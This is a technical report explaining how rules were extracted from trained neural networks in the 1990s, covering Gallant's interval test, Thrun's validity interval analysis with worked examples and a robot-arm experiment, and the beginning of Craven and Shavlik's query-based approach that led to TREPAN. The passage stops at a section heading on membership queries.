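# TREPAN and validity interval analysis: extracting rules from trained neural networks by querying and by interval proof

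## The problem around 1990: stating what a trained network has learned

Rule extraction produces a readable description, such as a set of if-then rules or a decision tree, of how a trained neural network classifies its inputs. This report covers two methods from the 1990s. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin–Madison introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN runs the network on many chosen inputs and fits a decision tree to the resulting classes. Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, based the method in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* on validity interval analysis, which starts from a proposed rule and passes ranges of values through the network to prove that the rule holds for every input it covers. Neither method tries to interpret the network's internal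 units one by one.

The networks of the time were mostly feedforward networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units. The input units hold the values of the features (a patient's age, say, or the presence of a symptom). Every later unit i adds up what reaches it from the layer below:

net(i) = w(i,1)·a(1) + w(i,2)·a(2) + … + θ(i)

Here a(j) is the activation of unit j, w(i,j) is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit i, and θ(i) is a constant called the bias. A squashing function then maps the sum to an activation. The usual choice was the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), which maps large negative sums to nearly 0 and large positive ones to nearly 1. Units between the input and output layers are called hidden units. A decision procedure turns the output into a class. With one logistic output unit, the procedure predicts the class when the activation exceeds 0.5,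 which happens exactly when the sum exceeds 0. With one output unit per class, it predicts the class of the most active unit. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error on a set of examples, after which the function is fixed.

Anyone who has a trained network can print out its weights, but they are hard to interpret. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives several reasons. A typical network of the period had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one feature on the output can depend on the values of others, and can even change direction. And the hidden units often form a distributed representation, in which each feature that would mean something to a doctor or a biologist is spread over many hidden units, and each hidden unit helps represent many such features. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules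 from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared this to Fermat's remark about his last theorem, from which readers learn that there has been a wonderful discovery but not what it was.

### Why anyone wanted rules

Craven's first reason for wanting to know what a trained network has learned is validation. People who rely on a classifier, in medical diagnosis for example, often want to know how it reaches its decisions before they trust it. Another reason is discovery, since training may pick up a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, and scientists can examine it only in a form they can read. A more modest aim is to explain a single decision, such as why a patient received a particular classification, which may not require describing the whole network. Craven adds that a readable model can suggest better input features and show how training has changed a theory that experts supplied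 at the start.

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich returned to the point in a chapter on medical uses, *A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. Experience with expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, had taught developers that users would not accept a system with no ability to explain itself. The chapter also names air traffic control, power plants and patient monitoring as areas where users would need to inspect a network's workings. It cautions that the extraction algorithms of the time could at best give an engineer some rules to compare with a specification, and did not prove that the network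 met it.

Readable rules can also be learned directly from the data, without a network. Craven argues for extracting them from a network because, on some problems, networks predict more accurately than methods that learn rules or trees. This is a fair reason, but the extracted description must then stay close enough to the network to keep some of that advantage while remaining short enough to read.

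### Conjunctions, trees and M-of-N tests

The simplest form of description is the conjunctive rule, which assigns class y if every condition on a list holds. For a true-or-false feature, a condition, or literal, requires the feature to be true or requires it to be false. For a numerical feature, a condition can require the value to lie in a certain range.

A decision tree combines many such rules. Craven gives an invented example for heart disease. The root tests the patient's resting electrocardiogram, with three possible outcomes. One leads directly to a leaf, an end point that assigns a class, here "disease" or "okay". The others lead to a further test, either of the patient's sex or of whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Every path from the root to a leaf is one conjunctive rule, and the rules never contradict each other because a case can follow only one path.

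Standard programs such as C4.5 and CART use labelled examples to grow decision trees from the top down. In its simplest version, C4.5 measures the uncertainty about the class at a node as −Σ p(j) log₂ p(j), where p(j) is the share of the node's examples that belong to class j. It picks the test that reduces the average uncertainty most, divides the examples by their outcomes on that test, and repeats this on each part. Afterwards it prunes branches that seem to fit chance patterns in the training data.

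An M-of-N test is a condition that is satisfied when at least M of N listed simple conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} is shorthand for

(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c).

Towell and Shavlik point out that the M-of-N form loses no generality, because M = N gives an ordinary conjunction and M = 1 gives an "or" of single conditions. It can also be much shorter, since a 5-of-10 test written out in full takes 252 conjunctions. The form suits networks, whose units add up pieces of evidence and compare the total with a threshold. Towell and Shavlik arrived at it after noticing that the long lists of conjunctions from an earlier algorithm kept repeating the same pattern. In their example, four separate rules for a unit A become "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A".

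### How to judge a description

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the extracted description and the network give the same class. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a classifier, whether the network or the description, gives the true class. The two are easy to confuse, and a little arithmetic helps. Suppose a network is right on 90% of the test inputs and a tree matches it on 95%. The accuracy of the tree could then be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether it departs from the network where the network was right or where it was wrong. Nor do two accuracy scores determine fidelity. A tree and a network that are both 90% accurate may err on different inputs, and so disagree on as many as a fifth of them. (The chapter by Andrews and colleagues defines fidelity as agreement between the "generalization performance" of the two, which is loose enough to allow either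 reading. The input-by-input comparison is the useful one.)

Besides fidelity, Craven asks for comprehensibility, scalability and generality. Comprehensibility means that experts in the field can understand the description. Researchers usually measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. Zilke also uses such counts in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, but concedes that there are good objections to size as the only measure. Scalability means that the running time and the length of the description remain manageable as the number of inputs and units grows. Generality means that the method does not require a special training procedure or a particular network architecture.

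Nobody should expect to get all of these at once. For patient monitoring, Andrews and colleagues suggest favouring accuracy and fidelity, at the expense of readability if necessary.

### Five inputs and one unit

What it takes for a rule to be true of a network is easiest to see in an example from Craven's thesis that has no hidden units at all. Five true-or-false inputs feed one output unit. True counts as 1 and false as 0. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the unit is active when

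6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0.

Take the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then the unit is active". Its three conditions contribute 6 + 4 − 0, and with the bias that makes 1. The rule leaves x3 and x4 free. The first of these can add 0 or 4, and the second adds nothing because its weight is zero, so the sum stays between 1 and 5 whatever values they take. The rule is valid. (The thesis prints 6 as the most that x3 and x4 can add. It should be 4, but the rule holds either way.)

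Without the condition "not x5", the rule also covers inputs where x5 is true, which subtracts 4 from the sum. If x3 is false for such an input, the sum falls to −3 and the unit is inactive, so the shorter rule is false. The other two conditions are also necessary. The original rule is therefore maximally general, meaning that removing any condition would make it false. The same calculation gives the following results for some neighbouring candidates.

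| Conditions | Lowest sum | Highest sum | Guarantees activation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, not x5 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| x1, x3, not x5 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| x1, x2 | −3 | 5 | no |
| x1, not x5 | −3 | 5 | no |
| x2, not x5 | −5 | 5 | no |

The three valid rules in the table describe the unit completely. They combine into one rule, x1 AND 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}, which does not include x4. The unit is active on 8 of the 32 possible inputs.

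Checking each candidate took one short calculation, because the signs of a single unit's weights determine the worst case. If the sum is still above 0 when every free input with a positive weight is 0 and every free input with a negative weight is 1, the rule holds for every combination of input values it covers. This check doesn't work for networks with hidden layers. An input may raise the activation of two hidden units, one of which pushes the output up and the other down, so no single weight shows which setting of that input is worst. Trying every combination the rule covers is possible, but the number of combinations doubles with each free input.

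### Searching for rules, and testing them

Many early methods treated extraction as a search through possible rules. With n binary features there are 3^n conjunctions, since each feature can appear as true, appear as false, or be absent. That is 243 for the five-input example and about 3.5 billion for twenty features. A typical search begins with the most general rule, which assigns every input to the class, and adds one literal at a time, testing each candidate against the network. A fixed order on the literals keeps the program from generating the same conjunction more than once. The search has to continue until it has found all, or at least most, of the maximally general rules, whereas an ordinary search stops when it reaches a goal.

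Saito and Nakano published one of the first such methods in 1988, for networks that diagnosed illnesses from symptoms. According to Craven, they kept the search small by setting separate limits on the number of positive and negated literals in a rule, and by considering only combinations of literals that occurred together somewhere in the training data. With twenty features, only 9,921 possible rules have three literals or fewer, but some networks have no valid rules that short. Towell and Shavlik found that for one of their molecular biology problems, the lowest safe limit could mean examining more than 100,000 sets of conditions.

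The test was the weaker part of the method. To check a candidate rule, Saito and Nakano set the inputs for its positive literals to 1 and all other inputs to 0, and ran the network. They then ran it again with the inputs for the negated literals also set to 1. They accepted the rule if the network predicted the class the first time but not the second.

On the five-input unit this works for "x1 and x2 and not x5": the first run gives a sum of 1, the second a sum of −3. If the unit had a sixth input, also with weight −4, the two runs would give the same sums as before, since x6 stays at 0 in both, and the method would accept the same rule. The rule would be false, because turning on x6 lowers the first run's sum from 1 to −3. The correct rule also needs "not x6", but a search limited to one negated literal would never reach it. Craven describes the same kind of failure for a rule that needs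 three negated literals when the limit is two.

In the six-input version, the rule covers eight input combinations. The first run tests one of them, and the second violates the rule's conditions, so it lies outside the region the rule covers. The rule is therefore accepted after checking only one combination in eight, and that proportion shrinks fast with more free features. Gallant, and later Thrun, replaced these sample runs with ranges of activation, so that passing the test would prove the rule.

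Even with the restrictions, Saito and Nakano obtained what Andrews and colleagues describe as an exceedingly large number of rules for a relatively simple medical problem.

### One unit at a time

Another way to reduce the search is to describe each hidden and output unit separately, as if it were the unit in the five-input example, and then combine the results. If the activations feeding a unit lie between 0 and 1, the sign of each weight determines whether a condition on that connection should be positive or negated, which cuts the candidates from 3^n to 2^n. The program then looks for subsets of incoming weights large enough to push the sum past the threshold whatever the activations on the remaining connections. Towell and Shavlik called these subset algorithms and regarded them as the state of the art in 1993. Their own version produced about 300 rules for each of two molecular biology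 problems, even with limits on how many it could return.

The number of subsets still doubles with each added connection. Sorting the weights first saves work, because if the largest weight cannot bring the sum above the threshold by itself, no other single weight can. The procedure described in AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) also sorts a unit's weights in descending order, then searches recursively for every subset whose sum exceeds the negative of the bias.

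Craven objects mainly to the assumptions these methods make. They treat every hidden unit as either on or off, but trained networks often use the values in between. Some also assume that each hidden unit means something by itself, which there is no reason to expect in a distributed representation. A rule set with an entry for every hidden unit also grows with the network, even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated than the smaller one.

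### What "pedagogical" means

The 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues supplied the vocabulary that the field still uses. Decompositional methods extract rules for individual hidden and output units and then assemble them. Pedagogical methods describe the network's outputs directly in terms of its inputs. Eclectic methods mix the two, typically by using the weights to guide an algorithm that learns rules from examples. Craven uses only two terms, "local" for methods that work unit by unit and "global" for methods that characterise the output classes directly in terms of the inputs. The categories are not sharply separated. The chapter by Andrews and colleagues classifies Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N algorithm as decompositional, but Zilke's thesis classifies it as eclectic because one of its steps considers the outcome of the whole network.

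Validity interval analysis is harder to classify, because it needs the network's weights and biases but is usually called pedagogical. Andrews and colleagues say pedagogical techniques assume no knowledge of the architecture and treat the network as a "black box", and Zilke similarly allows them access only to the network's input-output function. Validity interval analysis doesn't fit either description, since the outline of the algorithm that Andrews and colleagues give includes a step that excludes activation values inconsistent with the weights and biases. Both sources still class it as pedagogical, and Andrews and colleagues call it the "epitome" of the approach. The label does fit in another sense, which Andrews and colleagues also point out, because the extracted rules relate inputs to outputs and do not mention hidden units.

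TREPAN is also pedagogical in the stricter sense, because it needs only the class that the network assigns to each complete input. Any other classifier could replace the network without a change to the algorithm. TREPAN grew out of Craven and Shavlik (1994), *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, which proposed treating extraction as learning from these classifications instead of as a search. Validity interval analysis requires the weights and, as Craven notes, a continuous and monotonic squashing function in every unit.

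## 1993 to 1995: proving rules with validity interval analysis

### Gallant's interval test

Gallant (1993), in *Neural network learning and expert systems*, replaced Saito and Nakano's sample runs with ranges of values. Gallant was interested in expert systems that use a network instead of hand-written rules. Such a system often has to reach a conclusion while some inputs are still unknown. An input that a rule does not constrain poses the same problem, because the rule's conclusion must hold for every value the input could take.

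As Craven describes the test, it first fixes the inputs that the rule mentions and gives each of the others its full range of allowed values. A free true-or-false input gets the interval from 0 to 1. Every unit in the next layer then has a lowest and a highest possible sum. The lowest sum for unit i is

θ(i) + Σ w(i,j)·low(j) over the positive weights + Σ w(i,j)·high(j) over the negative weights,

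where low(j) and high(j) are the ends of the interval for unit j. Swapping low and high gives the highest sum. The squashing function turns the two sums into a lowest and a highest activation, and these feed the layer above. The test accepts the rule if the whole output interval lies on the right side of the decision threshold. Today's name for this kind of calculation is bound propagation: computing guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs from bounds on its inputs, layer by layer.

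The test is sound, meaning that it never confirms a false rule. Any input that the rule covers lies inside the input intervals, so each hidden unit's activation lies inside the interval computed for that unit, and the same is true of every later layer. If the whole output interval is on the correct side of the threshold, the output for that input is too.

On the five-input unit from the previous section, the calculation gives exactly the lowest and highest sums in the table. For a single unit, then, the test is also complete, meaning that it confirms every true rule. Hidden layers spoil this. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and three hidden units. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every unit pass on its sum without squashing it:

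h1 = x1
h2 = x2
h3 = 1 − (x1 + x2)/2
y = h1 + h2 + 2·h3

Substituting the first three lines into the fourth gives y = 2 for every input. Gallant's test calculates a range of [0, 1] for each hidden unit, and from those a range of [0, 4] for y. An output of 4 would need all three hidden units to be 1, but h1 and h2 are both 1 only when both inputs are 1, and then h3 is 0. The test misses this because it ignores the fact that the hidden units share their inputs. Craven likewise attributes the weakness to the test's assumption that the hidden units' activations are independent of one another, which is unlikely to be true in most networks.

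Suppose this network predicts class C whenever y is below 3.1. It then assigns every input to C, so one rule with no conditions describes it, but Gallant's test cannot confirm that rule. The test can only confirm rules for smaller boxes of inputs. For a box with sides w1 and w2, it puts y between 2 − (w1 + w2) and 2 + (w1 + w2), so it accepts any box whose sides add up to less than 1.1. Covering all the inputs takes four such boxes. If the threshold were 2.1, the single rule would still be true, but the test would need more than 400 boxes to cover the inputs. Craven also reports that the method may miss the maximally general rules and return overly specific ones.

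Using a different network would not fully solve the problem. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

### Validity intervals and linear programs

Thrun kept the intervals but changed how they propagate through the network. A validity interval is a lower and an upper bound on one unit's activation. Any unit can have one, including the output units. The default is [0, 1], which does not restrict the activation of a logistic unit. A set of validity intervals is consistent if at least one set of activations that the network can produce fits inside all of them. Validity interval analysis tries to show that a set is inconsistent by repeatedly narrowing the intervals to exclude values that no such set of activations could include.

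The method deals with one layer of weights at a time. Call the units below the weights P and the units above them S. Thrun wants to use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the variables have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The squashing function is in the way, since it is curved. It always rises, however, and so Thrun can invert it. An activation between a and b corresponds to a sum between σ⁻¹(a) and σ⁻¹(b), and for the logistic function

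σ⁻¹(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)).

For example, an activation between 0.5 and 0.9 means a sum between 0 and about 2.2. The default interval [0, 1] corresponds to the whole number line, so it imposes no restriction.

After this step, all the intervals in P and S amount to linear constraints on the activations x(k) of the units in P:

low(k) ≤ x(k) ≤ high(k), for every unit k in P
σ⁻¹(low(i)) ≤ Σ w(i,k)·x(k) + θ(i) ≤ σ⁻¹(high(i)), for every unit i in S

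The forward phase solves two linear programs for each unit in S to find the smallest and largest sums the unit can receive under all the constraints. The squashing function converts these sums into activations, and each activation replaces the old bound if it is tighter. The backward phase then finds the smallest and largest values of x(k) for each unit in P, again under all the constraints, and tightens those bounds in the same way. If the network has several layers of weights, the procedure works through all of them and then repeats, so that a restriction on the output can propagate down to the inputs and back up.

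In Gallant's test, information moves only from the inputs towards the output. Thrun's backward phase also uses a condition on the output to narrow the intervals of the hidden units, and through them those of the inputs. Each linear program takes all the constraints of its layer together, so if one hidden unit must be high, the resulting limit on the inputs can narrow the interval of another hidden unit that uses the same inputs. Craven concludes that Thrun's analysis detects valid rules that Gallant's test cannot confirm.

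The process converges because a bound can only move inwards or stay where it is. Thrun's paper does not give the rate. Maire's *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* (2000) showed that one run is enough when the network has a single layer of weights. With more layers, the process converges exponentially on average, so each further run removes a roughly constant share of the remaining distance to the limit. The limit can still be far from the network's true range.

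### Why a contradiction is a proof

To test the rule "if the inputs lie in box I, the class is C", Thrun supposes that the rule has an exception and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the network has one output unit and predicts C when its activation exceeds a threshold Θ. The input intervals are the sides of the box, and the output interval is [0, Θ], which contains exactly the activations that do not lead to C. Validity interval analysis then refines these intervals. If a layer's constraints have no solution, or a lower bound exceeds the matching upper bound, the intervals are inconsistent and the rule is true for every input in the box.

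The reasoning is the same as in any proof by contradiction. An exception to the rule would be an input in the box whose output is at most Θ. Its activations would lie inside all the starting intervals, and no refinement step could remove them, since each step removes only values that are incompatible with the constraints. So if the intervals become empty, there was no exception in the first place. (Thrun's wording is a little loose here. The paper says that a contradiction refutes the rule "I gives not-C" and that the rule "I gives C" follows. Refuting the first rule would only show that *some* input in the box belongs to C. The contradiction shows more than that, namely that no input in the box falls outside C.)

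If the refinement stops without a contradiction, the rule is neither proved nor refuted. It may have an exception, or the intervals may be too coarse to exclude one. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) describes the method as certain to identify every invalid rule but liable to reject valid ones. To find out which has happened, a user can run the network on inputs from the remaining region. A single input that the network classifies contrary to the rule would show that the rule has an exception, but failing to find one would leave both possibilities open.

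Networks with one output unit per class need a slightly different set-up. The unit for C is not the most active if any other output unit equals or exceeds it. If every output uses the same squashing function, comparing two activations amounts to comparing their weighted input sums, which is a linear constraint. The analysis can therefore run once for each rival class, assuming each time that the rival's unit equals or exceeds the unit for C, and a contradiction in every run proves the rule.

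### The three-hidden-unit network again

The small network whose output is always 2 shows both the benefit and the limits of the backward phase. Without any condition on the output, the linear programs remove no values, and y stays in [0, 4], as in Gallant's test.

With the threshold at 3.1, validity interval analysis tests the rule "every input belongs to C" by adding the constraint for the opposite output, y ≥ 3.1. Since h2 and h3 are at most 1, the equation for y requires h1 to be at least 3.1 − 1 − 2 = 0.1. Similarly, h2 must be at least 0.1 and h3 at least 0.55. Given the lower layer of weights, these bounds require both inputs to be at least 0.1, and because h3 ≥ 0.55, their sum is at most 0.9. So neither input can exceed 0.8. The following table gives the intervals after each step.

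| Step | x1 and x2 | h1 and h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Upper weights, first pass | [0, 1] | [0.1, 1] | [0.55, 1] |
| Lower weights, first pass | [0.1, 0.8] | [0.1, 0.8] | [0.55, 0.9] |
| Upper weights, second pass | [0.1, 0.8] | [0.5, 0.8] | [0.75, 0.9] |
| Lower weights, second pass | no solution | no solution | no solution |

In the last step, h1 and h2 require both inputs to be at least 0.5, so the inputs sum to at least 1. But h3 ≥ 0.75 requires a sum of at most 0.5. This contradiction proves the whole rule at once, while Gallant's test could establish it only in four pieces.

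If the threshold is lowered to 3, the opposite output becomes y ≥ 3. The true answer hasn't changed, since y is still always 2. The upper weights now require h3 to be at least 0.5, but they no longer restrict h1, which can be 0 if h2 and h3 are both 1. By symmetry, h2 is unrestricted too. The intervals are therefore [0.5, 1] for h3 and [0, 1] for the other two. In the lower layer, h3 ≥ 0.5 means that x1 + x2 ≤ 1. This excludes half of all the inputs, but it doesn't narrow the interval of either input taken alone. Input x1 can still be 0, and it can still be 1 if x2 is 0, so the analysis stops.

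Each layer has a solution on its own. The values h1 = h2 = 1 and h3 = 0.5 satisfy the upper weights, and x1 = x2 = 0.5 satisfies the lower weights, making all three hidden units 0.5. These solutions give the hidden units different activations, but each layer's linear programs pass only one interval per unit to the next. Intervals can only describe a box, so they cannot represent the restriction x1 + x2 ≤ 1, which cuts the box diagonally.

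By symmetry, the analysis finds a contradiction for any output below 1 but not for 1 itself. The tightest range it can prove for y is therefore [1, 3], half as wide as Gallant's [0, 4] but still far from the single value 2.

Every equation in this network is linear, so a single linear program covering both layers would give the exact answer. This does not work with squashing functions, which are nonlinear, but later verification methods approximate it by enclosing each function's curve between straight lines.

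*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether a set of propositional rules holds for a network is co-NP-complete. A single misclassified input refutes a false rule, and checking that input takes one run of the network, but true rules in general have no certificate this simple. Unless P = NP, no algorithm decides every case in polynomial time, so a test that is both fast and sound must be loose enough to leave some true rules unconfirmed. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a test misses many of the rules that people care about.

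### Proving M-of-N rules

Linear programming accepts any linear constraint, so Thrun's rules don't have to be boxes. Craven mentions that Thrun uses this to test M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N conditions to hold. Such a rule can be written as a linear inequality over true-or-false features, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each condition that requires a feature x to be true adds x to a sum, each one that requires it to be false adds 1 − x, and the sum must be at least M.

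The five-input unit has the description x1 AND 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}. As constraints on the inputs, this is

x1 = 1 and x2 + x3 + (1 − x5) ≥ 2.

With x1 at 1, the unit's sum 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 − 9 equals 4·(x2 + x3 + 1 − x5) − 7. The expression in parentheses is at least 2, so the sum is at least 1 and the unit is active. One linear program confirms a rule that took three separate conjunctions in the earlier table. Changing "2-of" to "1-of" lowers the minimum to −3 and removes the contradiction, which is correct because the "1-of" rule is false.

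The linear programs let true-or-false features take any value between 0 and 1, so a 2-of-3 condition also admits an input with all three features at two thirds. This made no difference for a single unit, but in a network with hidden layers, such an impossible input might fall in the wrong class and prevent the proof of a rule that holds for all the real ones. Allowing these extra inputs still can't lead to the proof of a false rule.

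The M-of-N rules in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* include rules with arbitrary linear conditions as a special case, and those in turn include ordinary propositional rules. Checking M-of-N rules is therefore at least as hard as checking either of the other kinds.

### Finding rules worth testing

Validity interval analysis checks rules that have already been proposed. Thrun gives two strategies for proposing them, which work in opposite directions.

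The specific-to-general search starts from a single example. Its input values form a box with sides of length zero, and running the network once proves the rule for that box by giving the class. The program then enlarges the box slightly and tests it again. As long as the analysis finds a contradiction, the larger rule replaces the smaller one. Craven gives the example of a rule that starts with x1 = 0.5 and relaxes it to "x1 between 0.3 and 0.5" while leaving the other features unchanged. The final box depends on which sides the program tries to move first. It may also stop short of the real class boundary, because a true rule can fail the test when the intervals are too coarse.

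The general-to-specific search keeps a list of unproven conjectures, starting with the broadest, "everything is in C" and "nothing is in C". When the analysis proves a conjecture, the program removes it and its complement from the list. Otherwise it splits the conjecture's box into smaller, disjoint boxes and adds a conjecture for each. The search ends when the list is empty, and the proven rules then describe the whole input space. For discrete features this is a breadth-first search from short rules to longer ones, much like the searches in the previous section but with a sound test. For continuous features the list may never become empty, because any box that the class boundary runs through contains inputs of both classes and has to be split again.

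According to Craven, Thrun used the breadth-first search for discrete features and the search from examples for real-valued ones, but described no method for problems with both. That would have excluded many practical problems, such as those involving medical records with both ages and yes-or-no symptoms.

As a third source of conjectures, Thrun suggests training an ordinary decision tree on the network's training data and using validity interval analysis to check the resulting rules. The tree's rules could be wrong about the network, but any that passed the check would be proven. Thrun does not report trying this.

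### The robot arm

The main experiment concerned a Mitsubishi RV-M1, a five-joint robot arm mounted on a table. Some combinations of joint angles would drive the arm's tip into the table and damage the robot. Thrun called a combination SAFE if the height z of the tip was at least 0, and UNSAFE otherwise.

The network was a model of the arm's geometry. From the joint angles it predicted the three coordinates of the tip and the angle between the manipulator and the table. Thrun trained it on 8,192 examples and gave it five hidden units. The inputs, outputs and internal activations are all continuous, which makes this a hard case for methods that treat each hidden unit as on or off, and a reasonable choice for showing what a method without that assumption can do. (The paper gives the number of input units as four. The extracted rules refer to five joint angles, however, and Corbett-Clark describes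 the problem as having five input variables, so "four" is probably a slip.)

Thrun used the search from specific to general. The program drew joint configurations at random, and whenever one was not covered by an earlier rule, it became the seed of a new one. One seed had joint angles of 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees. A box in five dimensions has ten sides, and the search managed to remove eight of them, leaving

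if a2 ≤ 90.5° and a3 ≤ 27.3°, then SAFE.

This rule places no limit on the other three joints and covers 17.1% of the configuration space by volume. It is very easy to read, and the analysis proves that the network's output matches the rule at every point in that region. The proof applies to the network's model of the arm, not to the physical arm.

Thrun often found rules this general when the seed lay near the centre of a class. Seeds close to the boundary, where the tip of the arm is near the table, led to much narrower rules. The next table gives the average results for both classes together. The last column is calculated from the cumulative figures.

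| Rules extracted | Average volume per rule | Volume covered by all of them | New volume per rule since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% | 0.20% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% | 0.015% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% | 0.0025% |

Thrun writes that, on average, 11 rules are enough to cover more than half of the space, but in his table even 100 rules cover only 47.8%. The table is more likely to be right. Corbett-Clark's summary of the experiment repeats its figures of 30.2% for 10 rules and 84.4% for 10,000.

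The rules also overlap heavily. Ten thousand rules with an average volume of 0.335% add up to 33.5 times the whole space, but 15.6% of the space is still uncovered. Each new seed is a point that no earlier rule covers, but the box grown from it mostly contains space that earlier rules already cover.

Thrun points out that no finite number of rules can cover everything, because the boundary between the classes is curved and the rules are boxes. A slanted straight boundary causes the same problem, and the boxes are easier to count. Take a square whose diagonal separates two classes, and fill one of the two triangles with boxes. The best single box covers half of the triangle and leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape. Three boxes cover three quarters and seven cover seven eighths, so each halving of the uncovered part takes about twice as many boxes. In five dimensions it can take up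 to sixteen times as many. The number grows somewhat more slowly for the arm, because turning its base doesn't change the height of the tip. Still, a reader who wanted a full account of when the arm is safe would have to go through thousands of rules, most of them about slivers of space near the table, and would find no rule for some of the configurations closest to a collision, which an operator has most reason to ask about.

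It is hard to tell from the experiment how much of this is due to the boxes and how much to loose intervals. Thrun doesn't report how often the analysis failed on a true rule.

Corbett-Clark discusses Thrun's method alongside Filer and Austin's 1996 method, and calls both "functional" because they map a set of inputs through the network to a set of outputs. The label fits better than "pedagogical". Filer and Austin propagated intervals only forward, much as Gallant did, and searched recursively for boxes that passed the test. On a problem with two continuous features and 49 examples, they needed 947 rules to reach 88% accuracy, compared with 96% for the network. On a second problem, with four features and 450 examples, they needed about 2,000 rules to come close to the network's accuracy, and cutting the number to about 60 lowered accuracy by roughly 20%. Box-shaped rules therefore also multiplied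 on problems much smaller than the robot arm.

### The MONK's problems

Results were better where the right answer was a short list of rules. Thrun, Mitchell and colleagues (1991) had compared many learning algorithms on the MONK's problems, three simple artificial tasks. The inputs are discrete and known rules determine the correct classes, so extracted rules can be compared with the rules that generated the data. Thrun applied the analysis to the network weights published with that comparison and reports that it recovered compact versions of the target concepts. Corbett-Clark calls the outcome satisfactory, with a small number of effective rules.

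The conference paper gives no figures for these tests or for the experiments with networks of other sizes. It cites a longer technical report for them, which the survey by Andrews and colleagues lists as *Extracting provably correct rules from artificial neural networks*. The MONK's result shows that the method can find a compact description when one exists. It is weaker evidence about networks trained on real data, where nobody knows whether one exists.

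### Thrun's own list of limits

The first shortcoming Thrun acknowledges is speed. Each pass through the network solves two linear programs for every unit on either side of every layer of weights. The robot-arm network, with five inputs, five hidden units and four outputs, requires 38 linear programs per pass. A single test may need several passes, and a single rule needs many tests as its box grows. Thrun observed reasonably fast convergence in all the experiments and extracted rules from larger networks in acceptable time, but warns that searching the space of rules without knowledge of the domain can take a very long time. He recommends combining the analysis with the more efficient search that Craven and Shavlik had just proposed.

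Craven reaches a similar verdict. He considers Thrun's method perhaps the most general in his review, since it handles both real-valued and discrete features and places few restrictions on the network, but he finds that it scales badly because it lacks an efficient search and often extracts overly specific rules. Duch, in *Understanding the data*, an undated tutorial on rule extraction, also calls the rules numerous and too specific, and wonders whether anyone has used the method much. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) groups it with other "explore and test" methods and notes that these are difficult to apply to large networks. The 2023 review describes simplifying the network's structure first as one remedy, but the rules then describe the simplified network.

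The second limit is the rule language. Thrun allows linear conditions but wanted a more expressive language. Corbett-Clark goes further, arguing that rules with sides parallel to the axes are intrinsically poor at describing the boundaries that networks produce. His own method approximates the squashing functions with straight segments to make the boundary explicit, then describes regions by their distance from a typical example. Thrun's analysis could in principle prove rules with slanted sides, so part of this objection applies to the search, which proposes only boxes in the robot-arm experiment.

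The third limit stopped the worked example at [1, 3]. Thrun recognises that analysing the layers separately makes the refinement "overly careful" and prevents it from detecting some correct rules. An optimiser that considered several layers at once could confirm more general rules, but the problem would no longer be linear. Thrun adds that efficient non-linear methods might find rules that do not describe the network accurately. Such a method can settle on a local optimum. If it returns 0.6 as the lowest output in a box when some corner of the box gives 0.4, it will confirm a false rule, so it lacks the guarantee that the linear version's caution provides.

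Thrun also raises a more basic doubt about whether any technique will ever map arbitrary networks accurately into compact sets of rules. He writes that "neural networks are their own best description". The robot arm supports this doubt, because its rules are all accurate but there are ten thousand of them. Perfect tests would remove the rules that are narrow because of loose intervals, but a curved boundary would still need endless small boxes.

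Thrun nevertheless ends the paper with the conjecture that validity interval analysis is a promising way to scale rule extraction to deep networks, meaning networks with many layers. A method that approximates each layer by rules makes a small error at each layer, and these errors can build up. Validity interval analysis avoids this problem because any rule it proves is true of the whole network, however many layers there are.

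The argument is correct about false rules but doesn't cover true rules that the method fails to prove. At each additional layer, the analysis can lose more of the dependencies between units, as it did in the example with one hidden layer, so the intervals can become looser with depth. For a deep network, the method could then prove only true rules that cover tiny boxes of inputs. Thrun's experiments could not settle whether this happens, and two decades later Zilke knew of no rule-extraction algorithm that had been explicitly tested on a deep network.

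## 1994: treating extraction as learning from queries

Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method, which Thrun recommended for choosing the rules to test, treats extraction as a learning problem instead of a search. The target concept, meaning the function to be learned, is the function the trained network computes.

Most learning programs have to work from a fixed set of labelled examples, because finding the true class of a new case takes a doctor or a laboratory. A program that learns from a network can instead make up any input and run the network to get its class. Even the original training examples get their classes from the network, because the aim is to describe what the network does, even when it wrongly classifies a sick patient as healthy.

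### Membership, subset and equivalence queries

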